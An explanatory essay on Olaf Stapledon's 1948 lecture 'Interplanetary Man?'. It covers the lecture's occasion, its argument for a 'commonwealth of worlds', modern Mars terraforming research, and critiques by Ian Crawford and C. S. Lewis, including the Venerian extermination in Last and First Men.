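# Olaf Stapledon's lecture "Interplanetary Man?" (1948) and the spread of life beyond Earth

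## What was "Interplanetary Man?" and how did it come about?

The English philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon gave *Interplanetary Man?*, a lecture on the purpose of space travel, to the British Interplanetary Society in London on 9 October 1948. He argued that we must decide what humanity should do with itself before we can say what it should do with the planets. He proposed a "commonwealth of worlds", a solar system settled by different human races that share their experience.

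Stapledon was 62 when he gave the lecture, and he died less than two years later. Born near Liverpool, he spent his early childhood in Port Said, Egypt, and read history at Oxford. He was a conscientious objector in the First World War and drove an ambulance in France and Belgium for the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker volunteer service. He took a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925, then turned to fiction to reach a wider public. *Last and First Men* (1930) is an imaginary history of eighteen successive human species over two billion years, and *Star Maker* (1937) attempts a history of the whole cosmos. He also wrote on ethics and politics and campaigned for peace and world government.

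The British Interplanetary Society, which hosted the lecture, had been promoting space travel since 1933. *Fantasy Review* (1948), a British magazine for science-fiction readers, put the Society's membership at 500 and reported that most members had been science-fiction fans before the war, but most were now aeronautical engineers and science students who wanted it to have the standing of a learned society. Members who were more interested in life on Venus than in exhaust velocities had become less prominent. Stapledon's talk, which opened the new lecture programme, was partly a gesture to them and to the general public.

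### The occasion and the text

Arthur C. Clarke, then an active member of the Society and later one of the world's best-known science-fiction writers, arranged the invitation. He had found *Last and First Men* in a public library as a boy and said that no other book influenced his life more. He left the first approach to A. E. Slater, who edited the Society's journal and had been to Stapledon's old school. Slater wrote to Stapledon in September 1946, and the talk took place two years later. In *Last and first man of vision* (1995), his Times Higher Education review of Robert Crossley's biography of Stapledon, Clarke recalled persuading Stapledon to give the talk and said it was the only time they met.

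Clarke placed the lecture at the "Charing Cross School of Art" on a Saturday evening. Long and Osborne, who chaired a symposium on Stapledon for the Society in 2011, place it at St Martin's School, 107 Charing Cross Road, which is almost certainly the same building. The Society advertised the lecture as covering "profound ethical, philosophical and religious questions", along with life on other worlds, the colonisation of planets and telepathic communication.

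Stapledon prepared the lecture carefully. Crossley, whom Clarke quotes, found a nine-page outline, two heavily revised longhand drafts and a 41-page typescript with further corrections in ink. According to *Fantasy Review*, Stapledon put the paper aside on the night and talked freely, so the printed text is not a transcript. The magazine reported a "republic of worlds" where the printed version has a commonwealth. It also reported that he conceded that interest in space flight might look like "sheer escapism", and joked that the gravity of a dead sun would suit only a creature he called "tripe-man". The report barely covers the long philosophical part of the printed lecture, which either Stapledon cut when speaking or the reporter skipped.

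The audience liked the lecture. R. A. Smith, an engineer on the Society's council, thanked Stapledon for a first inkling of why members felt as they did about their project, and said that the movement needed philosophers as well as technicians. Three popular newspapers carried notices, and the American magazine *Time* reported in October 1948 that the lecture had "hit an altitude record". Clarke remembered the publicity as wide but "usually facetious".

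The Society printed the paper in its journal in November 1948, with a summary of the discussion. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists the pages as 212–33. Clarke reprinted the lecture in his anthology *The Coming of the Space Age* (1967), and Sam Moskowitz included it in a 1979 collection of Stapledon's scattered pieces as *Interplanetary Man*, without the question mark. García Landa also lists a reprint in Crossley's *An Olaf Stapledon Reader* (1997). The Society's journal ran it again in 2012, after the symposium.

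The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, who spoke at the symposium, takes the question mark in the lecture's title as a sign that Stapledon did not think expansion into space was inevitable (Crawford 2012). The lecture's opening pages support this reading, since Stapledon was not even sure that humanity would survive long enough to try. Crawford's paper, *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, goes through the lecture part by part.

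### Three futures

Stapledon began by apologising for his lack of expertise. He told the engineers that he had failed organic chemistry in his school-leaving examination, and that he felt like someone who had written a children's story about a magic carpet and now had to address aeroplane designers. He then argued that knowledge had grown so much that nobody could speak with authority outside their own field, and that a society made up wholly of experts might lose sight of what its work was for. Somebody had to relate the findings of each field to the others, at the risk of annoying all the specialists, and he proposed to do this for space travel.

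He then compared the present with the whole human past, using a rough count of generations. He assumed that *Homo sapiens* was up to half a million years old and that a generation lasted 25 years, which gave about 20,000 generations. Civilisation had existed for the last 240 of these, and modern science had affected human life for about twelve. His own generation was the first with atomic power. He took the Earth to be two billion years old (geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion) and thought it should stay habitable for as long again, or some eighty million more generations. A very long future therefore depended on what a few people did next, and he wrote that "the river of human life has reached a precipice."

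He saw three ways over it:

- speedy annihilation, which might take all life on Earth with it;
- a world-wide totalitarian "ant-state", run on atomic power, with human beings reduced to robots;
- a new kind of human world, which uses science wisely and gives everyone the chance to develop such capacities as they have.

Stapledon insisted that the third was no longer a utopian dream. It had become physically possible, and only human ignorance, stupidity and ill will stood in the way. He expected it to involve danger and even tragedy, and compared the change to passing from infancy into adolescence.

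Stapledon had written about such a choice before, in his novel *Darkness and the Light* (1942). In the preface, he described two dispositions at war in the world, a will for darkness and a will for the light, and said he was expressing them symbolically, not prophesying. He also admitted that he had entirely failed to foresee fascism. The lecture's three futures are likewise best read as a way of making a choice vivid, rather than as prophecy.

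The list has several weaknesses as a forecast, which Crawford points out. He argues that human extinction would be much harder to bring about than the ruin of civilisation, as Stapledon had recognised in *Last and First Men*. He thinks a tyranny could not last for more than a small fraction of human history, and might well go on exploring space. He also argues that the third future does not belong on the same list as the other two, because it is an aspiration that many political arrangements could satisfy. The first and last criticisms are sound, but the claim about tyranny is weaker, because past tyrannies often fell to outside enemies and a world state would have none. The list's plainest omission is a fourth possibility, that rival states armed with nuclear weapons might neither destroy each other nor unite, as has been the case for the 78 years since.

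To show how serious the danger was, Stapledon said the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had suggested that it might be a law of nature that any species must destroy itself if it gains atomic power before unifying its society. Stapledon gave no reference. He connected the law with Haldane's essay collection *Possible Worlds* (1927), one essay in which helped to inspire *Last and First Men*, but the book doesn't explicitly state it. Haldane placed space travel several million years in the future. The "law" is better treated as Stapledon's own formulation of a thought he associated with Haldane. There is little basis for calling it a law, since humans are the only species known to have atomic power and their fate is still undecided.

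Stapledon amended Haldane's idea that a species is doomed if it gains atomic power before it unifies its society. In Stapledon's version, the species is doomed if it gains that power "before it disciplines itself to the true values". The ant-state shows why he wanted the change. It was one of the two outcomes he most feared, yet it would pass Haldane's test because it would be perfectly unified. Stapledon thought unity was necessary, but that a united humanity could still want the wrong things.

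### The planets in 1948 and now

The rest of the lecture depends on an assumption Stapledon took from the Society's work, that people would be able to land on the other planets within a few decades if all went well. No one has yet reached another planet, but the assumption proved cautious for the Moon. Clarke pointed out that men walked there less than 21 years after the lecture, and that Cold War rivalry had got humanity into space perhaps half a century early, although Stapledon had wanted it to sort out its own affairs first.

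Stapledon expected to find no intelligent life elsewhere in the solar system. The Moon had almost no air or water, and Mercury was too hot on one side and too cold on the other. Venus was "more temperate", with a thick atmosphere that apparently lacked oxygen. Mars had lost most of its air and water because its gravity was weak, though he reported "considerable evidence" of some sort of vegetation. He doubted that anything on Mars had evolved to a human level, because a small planet gives natural selection fewer varieties to work on and because conditions there had worsened quickly. The outer planets seemed to have the wrong atmospheres for life of an earthly type. He saw a slim chance of minute intelligent creatures on Jupiter, and digressed on flame-like organisms inside the Sun. In the discussion, Clarke thought him too pessimistic about simple life and counted fourteen bodies, excluding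 the four giant planets, with surfaces of over a million square miles.

If the planets were empty, people might alter them so that life from Earth could live there, which is now called terraforming. Stapledon did not use the word in the lecture, but Crawford counts *Last and First Men* among the earliest published references to the idea. Stapledon wanted people to start with the Earth by irrigating deserts and warming Antarctica, though he hoped many regions would stay wild. He considered Mars the most promising of the other worlds. He thought its crust held all the necessary materials, and that people with atomic power could thicken the air, increase the water supply, grow vegetation and raise the temperature. The Moon could become "distressfully habitable", but its artificial air would keep leaking away. Venus would be the hardest to change because it needed a different atmosphere and perhaps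 large amounts of manufactured water, but it might one day become a better home than the Earth.

A chemist in the audience objected that fissile materials were far too rare to alter climates. Stapledon replied that later generations might release energy from the lighter elements, as the stars do. Another speaker suggested sending plants ahead to change the air of Venus.

Spacecraft data have since disproved much of this picture. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and its atmospheric pressure is about ninety times the Earth's. Crawford thinks humans are unlikely to settle there for millennia, if ever. The Moon would need an atmosphere brought in from the outer solar system and constantly maintained. No probe has found vegetation on Mars.

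Mars nevertheless remains the best candidate, and scientists have recently returned to the question. *The case for Mars terraforming research*, published by DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025, gives the planet's average temperature as about −70 °C and the pressure of its carbon dioxide atmosphere as about 6 millibars, compared with roughly 1,000 at sea level on Earth. Pure liquid water cannot last on most of the surface. But Mars has enough ice to make a sea the size of Canada and more than 300 metres deep, and its soil holds the nutrients that life needs.

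They set out three stages. Engineers would first warm the planet by at least 30 °C, enough to start melting the ice. Hardy microbes, probably engineered for the purpose, would then grow and release oxygen. Over a much longer period, the oxygen would build up until more complex life could survive in the open. For the first stage, they consider mirrors in orbit, heat-trapping tiles on the ground and fine particles released into the air, all of which collect more sunlight or hold in more heat. They think such techniques could deliver the 30 °C "well within the century". None of these methods needs the atomic power on which Stapledon relied, so the chemist's objection, though fair, does not rule out the idea.

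DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate that photosynthesis alone would take millennia to produce breathable air across the planet, although domes 100 metres tall could be filled in a year or two. They are also less sure than Stapledon that Mars has everything required. It has no obvious source of an inert gas to serve the purpose nitrogen does on Earth, and it may not have enough of the compounds needed to take up the hydrogen left over when organisms split water for its oxygen. Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues (2026), in *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable*, add that one older scheme, releasing the planet's stored carbon dioxide to create a greenhouse effect, has proved unworkable. Stapledon had a similar scheme in mind when he spoke of thickening the air from the crust.

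DeBenedictis and colleagues worry most that terraforming could erase the record of Mars's past preserved in its rocks, ice and air, which scientists have barely begun to study. Stapledon did not raise this concern. It is also still unknown whether anything lives on Mars now. DeBenedictis and colleagues want a concerted search, and accept that finding life could justify strong protection for its habitat. Stapledon thought Mars probably already had plants, but he proposed growing "a suitable vegetation" there without saying what would happen to the existing plants.

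### The order of the lecture

The printed lecture has eight parts. The first four deal mostly with what might be possible. In the fifth, Stapledon reaches what he calls "the real crux of my subject". The sixth, by far the longest, hardly discusses the planets.

1. **Introduction:** the crisis of atomic power and the three futures.
2. **If the Planets are Inhabited:** war or co-operation with other intelligent races, and the evidence that there are none nearby.
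3. **If the Planets are Uninhabited:** exploration, the improvement of the Earth, and the remaking of Mars, the Moon and Venus.
4. **Adapting Man to the Planets:** the breeding of new human types to suit other worlds.
5. **What is it All For?:** luxury, power and human development as possible aims.
6. **Fundamental Values:** what a human being is, and what Stapledon means by "spirit", a way of living that strives for fuller awareness of the universe, fitting feeling about it and creative action in it.
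7. **A Commonwealth of Worlds:** the use of the planets that follows from those values.
8. **Man and the Cosmos:** a postscript on the stars, other minds and the possible purpose of the universe.

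## What did Stapledon think settling other planets was for?

Stapledon spent four parts of the lecture on what people might be able to do with the planets before he asked whether they should bother. Why not "just stay put on our native planet and muck along as before"? His answer fills parts five to seven and wanders a good deal, by way of love, the saints and the nature of abstract ideas. He did not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

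1. Three motives could govern what people do with the planets: luxury, power, and making the most of human capacities.
2. Luxury and power are not good enough as final aims.
3. To know what making the most of human capacities means, we must first know what human beings ought to do with themselves.
4. Values arise when a conscious being recognises needs outside its own bare awareness and adopts them. The more a mind is aware of, the more needs it can adopt.
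5. The best life is the one he called spirit, with its full awareness, fitting feeling and creative action. A fully awake mind sees this directly.
6. Only persons in community can live this way. A community does it better the more its members differ, as long as they have the imagination to enter into one another's points of view.
7. Races adapted to other planets would develop ways of living and understanding that people on Earth cannot now conceive.

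**Conclusion:** humanity should settle the planets with differently adapted races that share their experience, in a "commonwealth of worlds".

Most of the difficulties lie in what he says about the awake mind (premise 5) and about diversity (premise 6).

### Luxury and power

Stapledon thought a humanity bent on luxury would use the planets to give everyone the privileges only millionaires had in 1948. Machines would do the drudgery, food and amusements would come at the press of a button, and drugs would cure any boredom. He partly had Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* in mind. He conceded that some luxury is harmless and even civilising, but thought that too much degraded people, and he expected most of his audience to agree.

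He also gave an evolutionary reason. Human beings rose through versatility and intelligence, and their intelligence would waste away if they became perfectly adapted to surroundings that never changed. Such a society might last for millions of years, but sooner or later something would change and nobody would be intelligent enough to deal with it. He told the members of the British Interplanetary Society that if this was all their work would lead to, they had better stop paying their subscriptions.

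This reason shows that a life of pure comfort would be risky, but not that anything is wrong with it while it lasts, and it could last millions of years. A society could also reduce the risk by keeping some of its members alert. So the case against luxury depends on the account of value later in the lecture. Crawford quotes a lecture Stapledon gave in France in 1947, in which Stapledon accepted the greatest happiness of the greatest number as a proper goal but denied that it was enough.

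Power was a subtler temptation, which Stapledon compared to the urge to carve one's initials on trees and school desks. He thought this urge harmless in itself, even worthy. He saw it in children making mud pies and adults building empires, though they usually claimed to be making magic castles or spreading civilisation. He warned that once humanity had solved its urgent problems, it might drift into thinking that its purpose was to make ever bigger marks on an ever bigger environment. The rulers of a world state would be especially prone to this, and would persuade everyone else that dominating nature was the right goal. They would say that they wanted the planets for raw materials, but their underlying motive would be an unadmitted desire for power, which Stapledon thought no different in principle from a boy's desire to throw stones at windows.

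Stapledon had rejected mastery of nature as a goal in 1947. Tara Smith, in *Voices to the Future*, describes his notes for a student debate in Manchester that year, in which he explained progress as growing awareness and creative action. The objection to power is better than the objection to luxury because we can always fairly ask what leaving a mark on Mars is for, without relying on a forecast.

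That left the aim of making the "most" of man, which Stapledon admitted was extremely vague. It might mean that whatever people want is good, or that people serve some end that doesn't depend on what they are like at present. He said that each was true in a sense, just as an electron is in one sense a particle and in another a train of waves. The comparison doesn't help much. *A Modern Theory of Ethics* (Stapledon, 1929) gives a clearer answer: every person's fulfilment is good in itself, and every person is also, without paradox, a means to the fulfilment of something larger.

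### Where values come from

To make this aim more specific, Stapledon asked what a human being is. Biologically, he said, man has "specialized in being unspecialized", which explains his dominance over other species. But while a bird is almost perfect for flight, he said, man is little better than a clumsy flying lizard in his own medium of thought, art and personal feeling. Human beings differ from other animals in their power to notice likenesses and differences, which lets them solve new problems, form abstract ideas and use language. They can also turn this attention on themselves and on each other, and so become persons.

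Stapledon's example is a couple, John and Jane. When John really loves Jane, he not only has pleasant feelings about her but is also aware of her as a conscious being with her own character, needs and capacities. He accepts her as she is, takes responsibility for her and depends on her, and knowing her changes him. Their interests still conflict, but both also cherish the "we" they form together. In *Personality and Liberty*, an article for the journal *Philosophy*, Stapledon (1949) insisted that this "we" is a partnership of wholly distinct individuals, not a group mind.

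Stapledon used the couple as evidence that people can care about something other than themselves for its own sake. He accepted that love has survival value and could be plausibly explained by primitive impulses and social conditioning, but he rightly denied that this explanation was complete. A mother cares about her child for the child's own sake, even if her love evolved because it helped her children to survive.

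He then described the things a mind can be aware of as a series of widening "rings of objectivity":

- one's own body in its physical surroundings, with its needs for food, sleep and sex;
- persons, starting with oneself and a few others, such as one's mother;
- societies, up to humanity as a whole;
- abstract ideas, the most important of which is spirit.

An infant knows only its body, and discovers the rest as it grows. In the inner rings, a person can "espouse" needs, which means recognising them and wanting them fulfilled. A man whose body needs food espouses that need and wants to eat, and John espouses Jane's needs in much the same way. Stapledon called needs objective because they are facts that a person discovers and can be mistaken about, even when they are the needs of one's own personality.

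Stapledon had worked out the idea in detail almost twenty years earlier, in 1929. He held that all conscious striving was the "espousal" of some tendency that already existed, such as an organism's tendency to keep itself alive. "Good" meant the fulfilment of a tendency, and "better" meant more fulfilment. The ideal was the greatest possible fulfilment of the universe's capacities, including those that would appear only if its parts were better organised. He thought an unfulfilled need had a claim on anyone able to serve it. He did not try to prove this, and called our sense of such claims "a brute fact of experience".

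In the 1929 book, a need mattered whether or not anybody recognised it. Stapledon departed from this in the 1948 lecture when he said that all values arise from conscious espousal. Taken literally, that would mean that a need nobody had noticed had no value. He probably did not intend this, since he went on treating needs as objective.

The other, more important change is that he dropped the rule that more fulfilment is better, and with it his way of ranking conflicting needs. The rule was always hard to apply. In the book he had asked how many amoebas' fulfilments would equal one man's, but found no figure. In the 1949 article Stapledon proposed that two people's needs outweigh one person's, other things being equal, and that needs from a higher level of personal growth outweigh those from a lower one. He admitted that this was very controversial. His lecture to the Society included neither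 version and relied on the verdict of the awakened mind instead.

Spirit is how a mind lives when it keeps widening like this. Stapledon wanted its feelings to be free of prejudice in favour of oneself, one's family, one's nation or "even the human species". He compared spirit to the law of gravity, because both are implied in how things behave. The comparison is weak, since falling bodies always follow the law but people often fail to live well. His account also depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which he applied to both feeling and action but didn't explain. The 1949 article defines the appropriate attitude to a need as espousing it, unless it conflicts with a more important need.

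### What the planets would add

Stapledon thought people should deal with other planets "precisely" as with the Earth, using their resources to give everyone the best chance of awareness, love and creative work. The aim, which people could also pursue without leaving the Earth, is to make humanity an example of what he called personality-in-community, a society of very different individuals united by mutual insight and sympathy. Parrinder's *The Earth is My Footstool* (2012) likewise describes space travel in Stapledon as a means to develop the full possibilities of the human species.

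Stapledon thought that settling other planets would make humanity more varied. Each adapted race would live in its own way and contribute its own view of the universe, and by pooling their experience the races could reach levels of mental and spiritual development that nobody can now imagine. Stapledon did not say why a new planet should produce a new outlook, but his theory suggests a reason. If a mind starts from the needs of a body in its surroundings, then a mind with a different body in different surroundings would start from different needs and might come to value different things.

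Stapledon offered two analogies. In a really satisfactory marriage, he said, husband and wife are as different as possible, but each has enough imagination to share the other's interests. He also said that America and Russia each held important truths that the other ignored. If they avoided war and learned from each other, humanity might end up wiser than if they had never clashed. He hoped Britain would help bring the two half-truths together.

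Both analogies depend on the proviso about imagination, which Stapledon repeated for individuals, races and spouses. Without imagination, diversity would produce worlds that had nothing to offer one another or were at war. But he did not say how to ensure it. He listed good vision, high intelligence, co-operativeness and manual dexterity as the human traits that breeders must never sacrifice, but left out imagination.

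The audience had doubts as well. Arthur C. Clarke thought that a civilisation of even a dozen worlds would strain the human mind to the utmost. Another member asked about beings with entirely different senses from ours. Stapledon replied that such beings were impossible, because any race in our physical universe must perceive and handle matter, and so must share some of our senses. This is a reasonable answer about perception, but shared senses do not guarantee sympathy. Human beings all have much the same senses, and Stapledon had already lamented their inability to unite. Parrinder notes that the superhumans and aliens in Stapledon's novels are never beyond human comprehension, but Stapledon invented them, so they are not evidence that real ones would be comprehensible.

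### Does diversity follow from spirit?

The definition of spirit requires full and true awareness of the universe, but not diversity. One very capable mind, or a million similar ones, might in principle achieve that awareness. To justify diversity, Stapledon must also assume that any one kind of mind misses things that another would notice, and that minds can pass on what they notice. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are claims about how minds work, and the value of a commonwealth would depend on how far they are true.

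Stapledon had faced a version of this problem in a 1929 book, where he asked why there should be more than one individual if each should ideally know everything. He gave two answers. Each person contributes a "unique original quota" to the common work, and some goods, such as companionship, loyalty and love, can exist only in groups. The second answer justifies having many people but does not require them to be very different. The first comes closer to requiring this, especially when combined with another argument in the book. If two people make the same discovery, he argued, each fulfills a capacity, but society gains nothing from the duplication. By the same reasoning, a dozen planets with the same outlook would contain more fulfilled people than one planet, but their inhabitants would together understand the universe no better.

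So there is a decent argument for some diversity, but Stapledon claims that "the greater the diversity of individuals the better", and the proviso weakens this stronger claim. The more two races differ, the more each could learn from the other, but the harder that learning becomes. At some point, further difference must hinder learning more than it helps. The marriage analogy obscures this because even the most unlike husband and wife belong to the same species and usually speak the same language.

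The value of diversity is also an incomplete reason to settle other planets, because people on Earth already differ greatly in culture and outlook and understand one another badly. A critic could say that humanity should learn to pool the experience it has before it breeds new races to supply more. Stapledon would probably have agreed about the order, since he wanted people to improve the Earth first. The planets would then be worth settling for experience that no arrangement of life on Earth could supply, but he had no evidence of how much such experience they would offer.

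### The verdict of the awakened mind

Stapledon held that the supreme worth of spirit is "given" to an awake mind and needs no support from philosophy or religion. He added that the mind must not be obsessed with some minor good, such as power, or bemused by a theory, such as materialism or theism. This looks circular, because Stapledon can always reply that anyone who denies that spirit is the highest good is half asleep, obsessed or bemused.

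Stapledon had a partial defence, because he also described wakefulness without mentioning spirit. Everybody knows the difference between being more and less responsive to their surroundings, and we trust our more wakeful states because accurate awareness makes our efforts more likely to succeed. This gives an independent test of how awake a mind is. It is a reason to trust awake minds about facts, but less clearly a reason to trust them about values. A good confidence trickster succeeds because he understands his victims very well. Stapledon would say that the trickster is obsessed with a minor good, his own gain. But to call it minor, Stapledon needs the ranking of goods that the awake mind was supposed to provide, so his argument is still circular.

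The 1929 theory offers a possible solution, since it ranks goods by how much they fulfil rather than by who approves of them. But the awakened mind is then no longer the final judge, and the ranking depends on whether anyone can compare one fulfilment with another.

Stapledon also appealed to the testimony of saints and sages of East and West, who had described a similar way of life. He thought ordinary people could find the beginnings of it in their own experience if they took a little trouble. Agreement between separate traditions is some evidence, but it would be stronger if he had not removed the beliefs about God and the universe on which they disagreed. He admitted that the ancient teachers would not have been satisfied with what was left.

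In the last part of the lecture, Stapledon claimed that all beings who reach or surpass the human level, in any galaxy, will recognise the same ideal. He called it "nonsense" to suppose that they might permanently seek quite different values. In the discussion, the engineer R. A. Smith said it was hard to feel any kinship with some of the weirder types of "man" in the lecture. Stapledon answered that he could accept any form of life, however alien, if it was committed to the fundamental values, which he said held for all races at all times.

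Crawford calls this claim "little more than an assertion". He thinks it at least as likely that minds which evolved separately, with different biologies and ethical systems, would be too diverse to work together constructively. His paper came from the Society's Stapledon symposium of 23 November 2011, where the other speakers dealt mainly with the novels and cosmic speculation. *Star Maker the Philosophy of Olaf Stapledon* (Long and Osborne, 2011) reports that Crawford spoke last and argued that we have to justify wanting another planet, since we have not treated the Earth very well.

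Crawford's criticism is fair, and the younger Stapledon would have had some sympathy with it. In 1929 he warned people not to think of themselves as "moral legislators for the universe", and imagined subtler minds in other star systems justly condemning our best ideals. He already believed in a single ideal for the whole universe, but doubted that human beings knew what it was. His later claim is plausible for accurate awareness, which almost any capable mind will want because it helps with whatever else the mind wants. Love and unprejudiced feeling are not useful in this general way, and Stapledon gave no argument that every advanced mind must value them, beyond saying that the ideal is implied in the nature of personality.

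The commonwealth of worlds does not depend on the claim, because all its members would descend from human beings. Crawford likewise argues that colonists of other stars should find it easier to form a community than minds with separate origins would, because they would share a biology and perhaps some ethics.

### Science and resources

Crawford accepts most of Stapledon's argument. He agrees that we must decide what humanity is for before we decide what to do with the planets, and that the goal would be worth pursuing even if nobody ever left the Earth. On motives, his main complaint is that Stapledon undervalued science and material resources.

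Stapledon left scientific curiosity off his list of motives because it was "not likely to be the determining factor". Crawford thinks later events have proved him right, since geopolitics drove both the Apollo Moon landings and the International Space Station. But Crawford also thinks Stapledon should have given science more weight, because it is a key part of human intellectual development.

The lecture contains a good reply, which is that spirit begins with awareness of the universe, so science is part of the goal itself and hardly needs a separate place among the motives. In the discussion Stapledon said that scientific work must not be "too utilitarian" and must always be opening new frontiers, and in 1929 he had made "ceaseless exploration of the universe" part of the ideal. Earlier in the lecture he also suggested that people might learn everything really significant about the planets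 by flying round them without landing. If so, science is a reason to explore the planets but not to settle them, and his question was about settling. His mistake was to use two standards, dismissing science because few people would act on it but judging luxury and power by whether people ought to act on them.

Crawford points out that humanity as a whole is in no danger of becoming too rich. He cites a projection of ten billion people by 2070 and argues that energy and materials from space may help give them all a decent standard of living without ruining the Earth's environment. Settlers would also need to use the resources of the planets they lived on.

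Stapledon could have accepted nearly all of this. He rejected luxury only as the "sole purpose" of using the planets, and said that people should use the planets' resources in ways that advance the life of the spirit. He wanted science to raise living conditions for everyone, and he expected a generation free from want and fear to look for something more than comfort. The two men differ in emphasis, since Crawford includes human well-being in his summary of the ultimate goal, alongside unity, diversity and intellectual and aesthetic potential, while Stapledon's definition of spirit does not mention well-being. Stapledon also never said how much comfort is too much, which anyone deciding whether to mine an asteroid would need to know.

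## Who should go, and what did he fear from conquest?

Stapledon did not think humanity as it stood was fit to settle other planets. Early in the lecture, he considered what would probably happen if people arrived still divided into hostile states, and what might happen if they united first.

### Inhabited and empty worlds

Stapledon thought that if the planets had intelligent inhabitants, humanity might either fight them or co-operate with them. A war might unite humanity for a while, as the threat from Hitler had united Russia and the West, but it would end either in humanity's ruin or in victory and the exploitation of the conquered. He thought co-operation very unlikely while people could not even unite among themselves. He expected the Earth's "rival imperialisms and ideologies" to fight each other on other worlds, tyrannise the native peoples and finally destroy them. In his view, only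 a united humanity had some chance of living with its neighbours to the benefit of both.

He did not explain why division would be so deadly for the natives. Colonial history suggests a reason, since European powers often seized territory partly to keep it from each other. A government that expects a rival to take a planet has little time to learn the inhabitants' language, and if it holds back, the rival may take the planet anyway. So division probably makes conquest worse, but unity wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because a single power can also want land.

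Crawford suggests a third possibility, a cold war based on fear or mutual incomprehension, though he doubts it would last. He also notes that Stapledon assumed the aliens would be united. If they weren't, a united humanity would have to deal with several alien powers at once, with new chances of conflict.

Stapledon thought that if the planets were empty, a divided humanity would race to annex them. He expected a struggle between America and Asia, with Europe as the battlefield, and thought it might spread to Mars. The first explorers might need weapons against other explorers. He had heard that an American wanted to annex the Moon for industry, and asked whether the first flag beyond the Earth must be the Stars and Stripes, "and not the banner of a united Humanity". He thought a united humanity would explore out of curiosity and a love of adventure, and might later settle the planets.

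In the discussion, the audience returned to the subject. One member asked what would happen if we met a race at about our own level of culture: "Which would pickle which?" Another said we must educate inferior races and not put them in reservations. Stapledon hoped we would co-operate with our equals and not treat them as we had treated "the aborigines". He said that if a superior race turned the Earth into a reservation, we would lose the will to live, and that would be the end of humanity. He agreed about education, provided it raised the pupils and did not drag them "down to our level".

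His remark about the reservation is the most useful of these answers, because it applies even if the keepers are kind. If a well-run reservation would destroy us, we should not build one for anyone else. Education is better, but the teachers still have to decide who is inferior, and conquerors have usually decided that the people they conquered are.

### The killing of the Venerians

In *Last and First Men*, Stapledon had already imagined people making such a decision. The Fifth Men, a species much more advanced than ours, discover that the Moon will break up and make the Earth uninhabitable in less than ten million years. They choose Venus as their new home and start splitting the water of its ocean to fill the air with oxygen. They assume nothing can live in water without dissolved oxygen. Then their stations and ships begin to explode, because a civilisation in the ocean is defending its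 water. Its members are creatures the size of swordfish that get their energy from radioactive atoms and build cities on the seabed.

The Fifth Men see that they face a grave moral problem. They remember that Martians once invaded the Earth, no doubt believing themselves nobler than human beings. They try to negotiate and fail. They then find several reasons for going ahead:

- Humanity will die if it stays on the Earth.
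- The Venerians seem mentally inferior. They might be so superior that humans cannot tell, but the same could be said of jellyfish.
- Their radioactive matter is running out, so they are doomed anyway.
- They will not stop attacking, even when their attacks kill thousands of their own kind.
- The new oxygen is already burning their tissues and will exterminate them within a few thousand years, so a quick death would be kinder.

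A fleet of submarines then destroys all the native animal life in the ocean.

Only the first reason has much weight. The Fifth Men caused the suffering they offer to cut short, and they could have stopped. They judge the Venerians' minds without understanding a word of their language. The argument that the victims are doomed would also justify killing the Fifth Men, who will not last for ever either.

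The narrator, a man of the remote future, reports two reactions to the killing. One was guilt, which he calls "unreasoning". It helped to break the settlers' confidence, and their descendants on Venus sank into ignorance and burned their books. The other was a grave elation, in which the killing seemed "terrible, but right", an act done without hate that had sharpened the species' spiritual hearing. The narrator plainly prefers the elation, which he identifies with courage and contrasts with despair.

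The story complicates the lecture's argument, because the Fifth Men exterminate another intelligent race even though they have a single world community and an "almost perfect social order". Stapledon had already shown that unity was not enough to protect native peoples. In the lecture he asked for true values as well, but did not say what people with true values should do if they could survive only by taking somebody else's world.

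### Lewis's charge

The Christian writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis thought such stories wicked. In a letter of December 1938, reproduced in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis’ 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019), he said that *Last and First Men* and an essay by Haldane had spurred him to write his first space novel, *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938). He thought both had a "desperately immoral outlook", which he tried to pillory through the physicist Weston. In a speech quoted in The Space Review's *C.S. Lewis and his Space Trilogy, then and now*, Weston tells the Martians that humans may replace them by "the right of the higher over the lower". The Fifth Men's second reason is close to Weston's argument.

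In the sequel, *Perelandra* (1943; online at Faded Page, 2014), Lewis attacks the idea that humanity, having corrupted its own planet, must at all costs "seed itself over a larger area". He says this idea is circulating in "little Interplanetary Societies and Rocketry Clubs", and that its supporters would welcome the destruction or enslavement of other species. He calls the distances between worlds "God's quarantine regulations". Stapledon gave his lecture to such a society five years later, so Lewis was attacking the movement and the earlier novels, not the lecture.

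But *Perelandra* also contains ideas very like those in the lecture. Since his trip to Mars, Weston has come to think that preferring humans to Martians was mere prejudice, and he now wants to spread "spirituality" and not the human race. He says he has worked for himself, for science and for humanity, and now works "for Spirit itself". Stapledon would likewise ask his audience to give up prejudice in favour of their own species and to use the planets "for the spirit". Weston is not simply a portrait of Stapledon, however. Smilde, in *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, Perelandra*, connects this part of Weston's creed with the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan and the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who taught "emergent evolution", the theory that new things such as mind appear in nature by sudden, unpredictable steps.

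Ransom, the hero, tells Weston that there is nothing especially fine about being a spirit, since the Devil is one too, and that Christians worship God because he is wise and good. Later he asks whether Weston would commit murder, betray England to the Germans or print lies as research if this Spirit prompted him. Weston says yes each time, which shows the danger of a goal that overrides all ordinary duties, since it can be used to excuse anything.

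This charge applies directly to *Last and First Men*. The Fifth Men excuse a massacre on the grounds that they rank higher than their victims, and the narrator even credits the massacre with spiritual benefits. Lewis later wrote to Arthur C. Clarke that a point of view like Weston's was "on the way", and gave Stapledon as an example. The letter appears in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015), along with Lewis's definition of scientism as the belief that the survival of our species is the supreme moral end, even if we must lose pity, happiness and freedom to achieve it.

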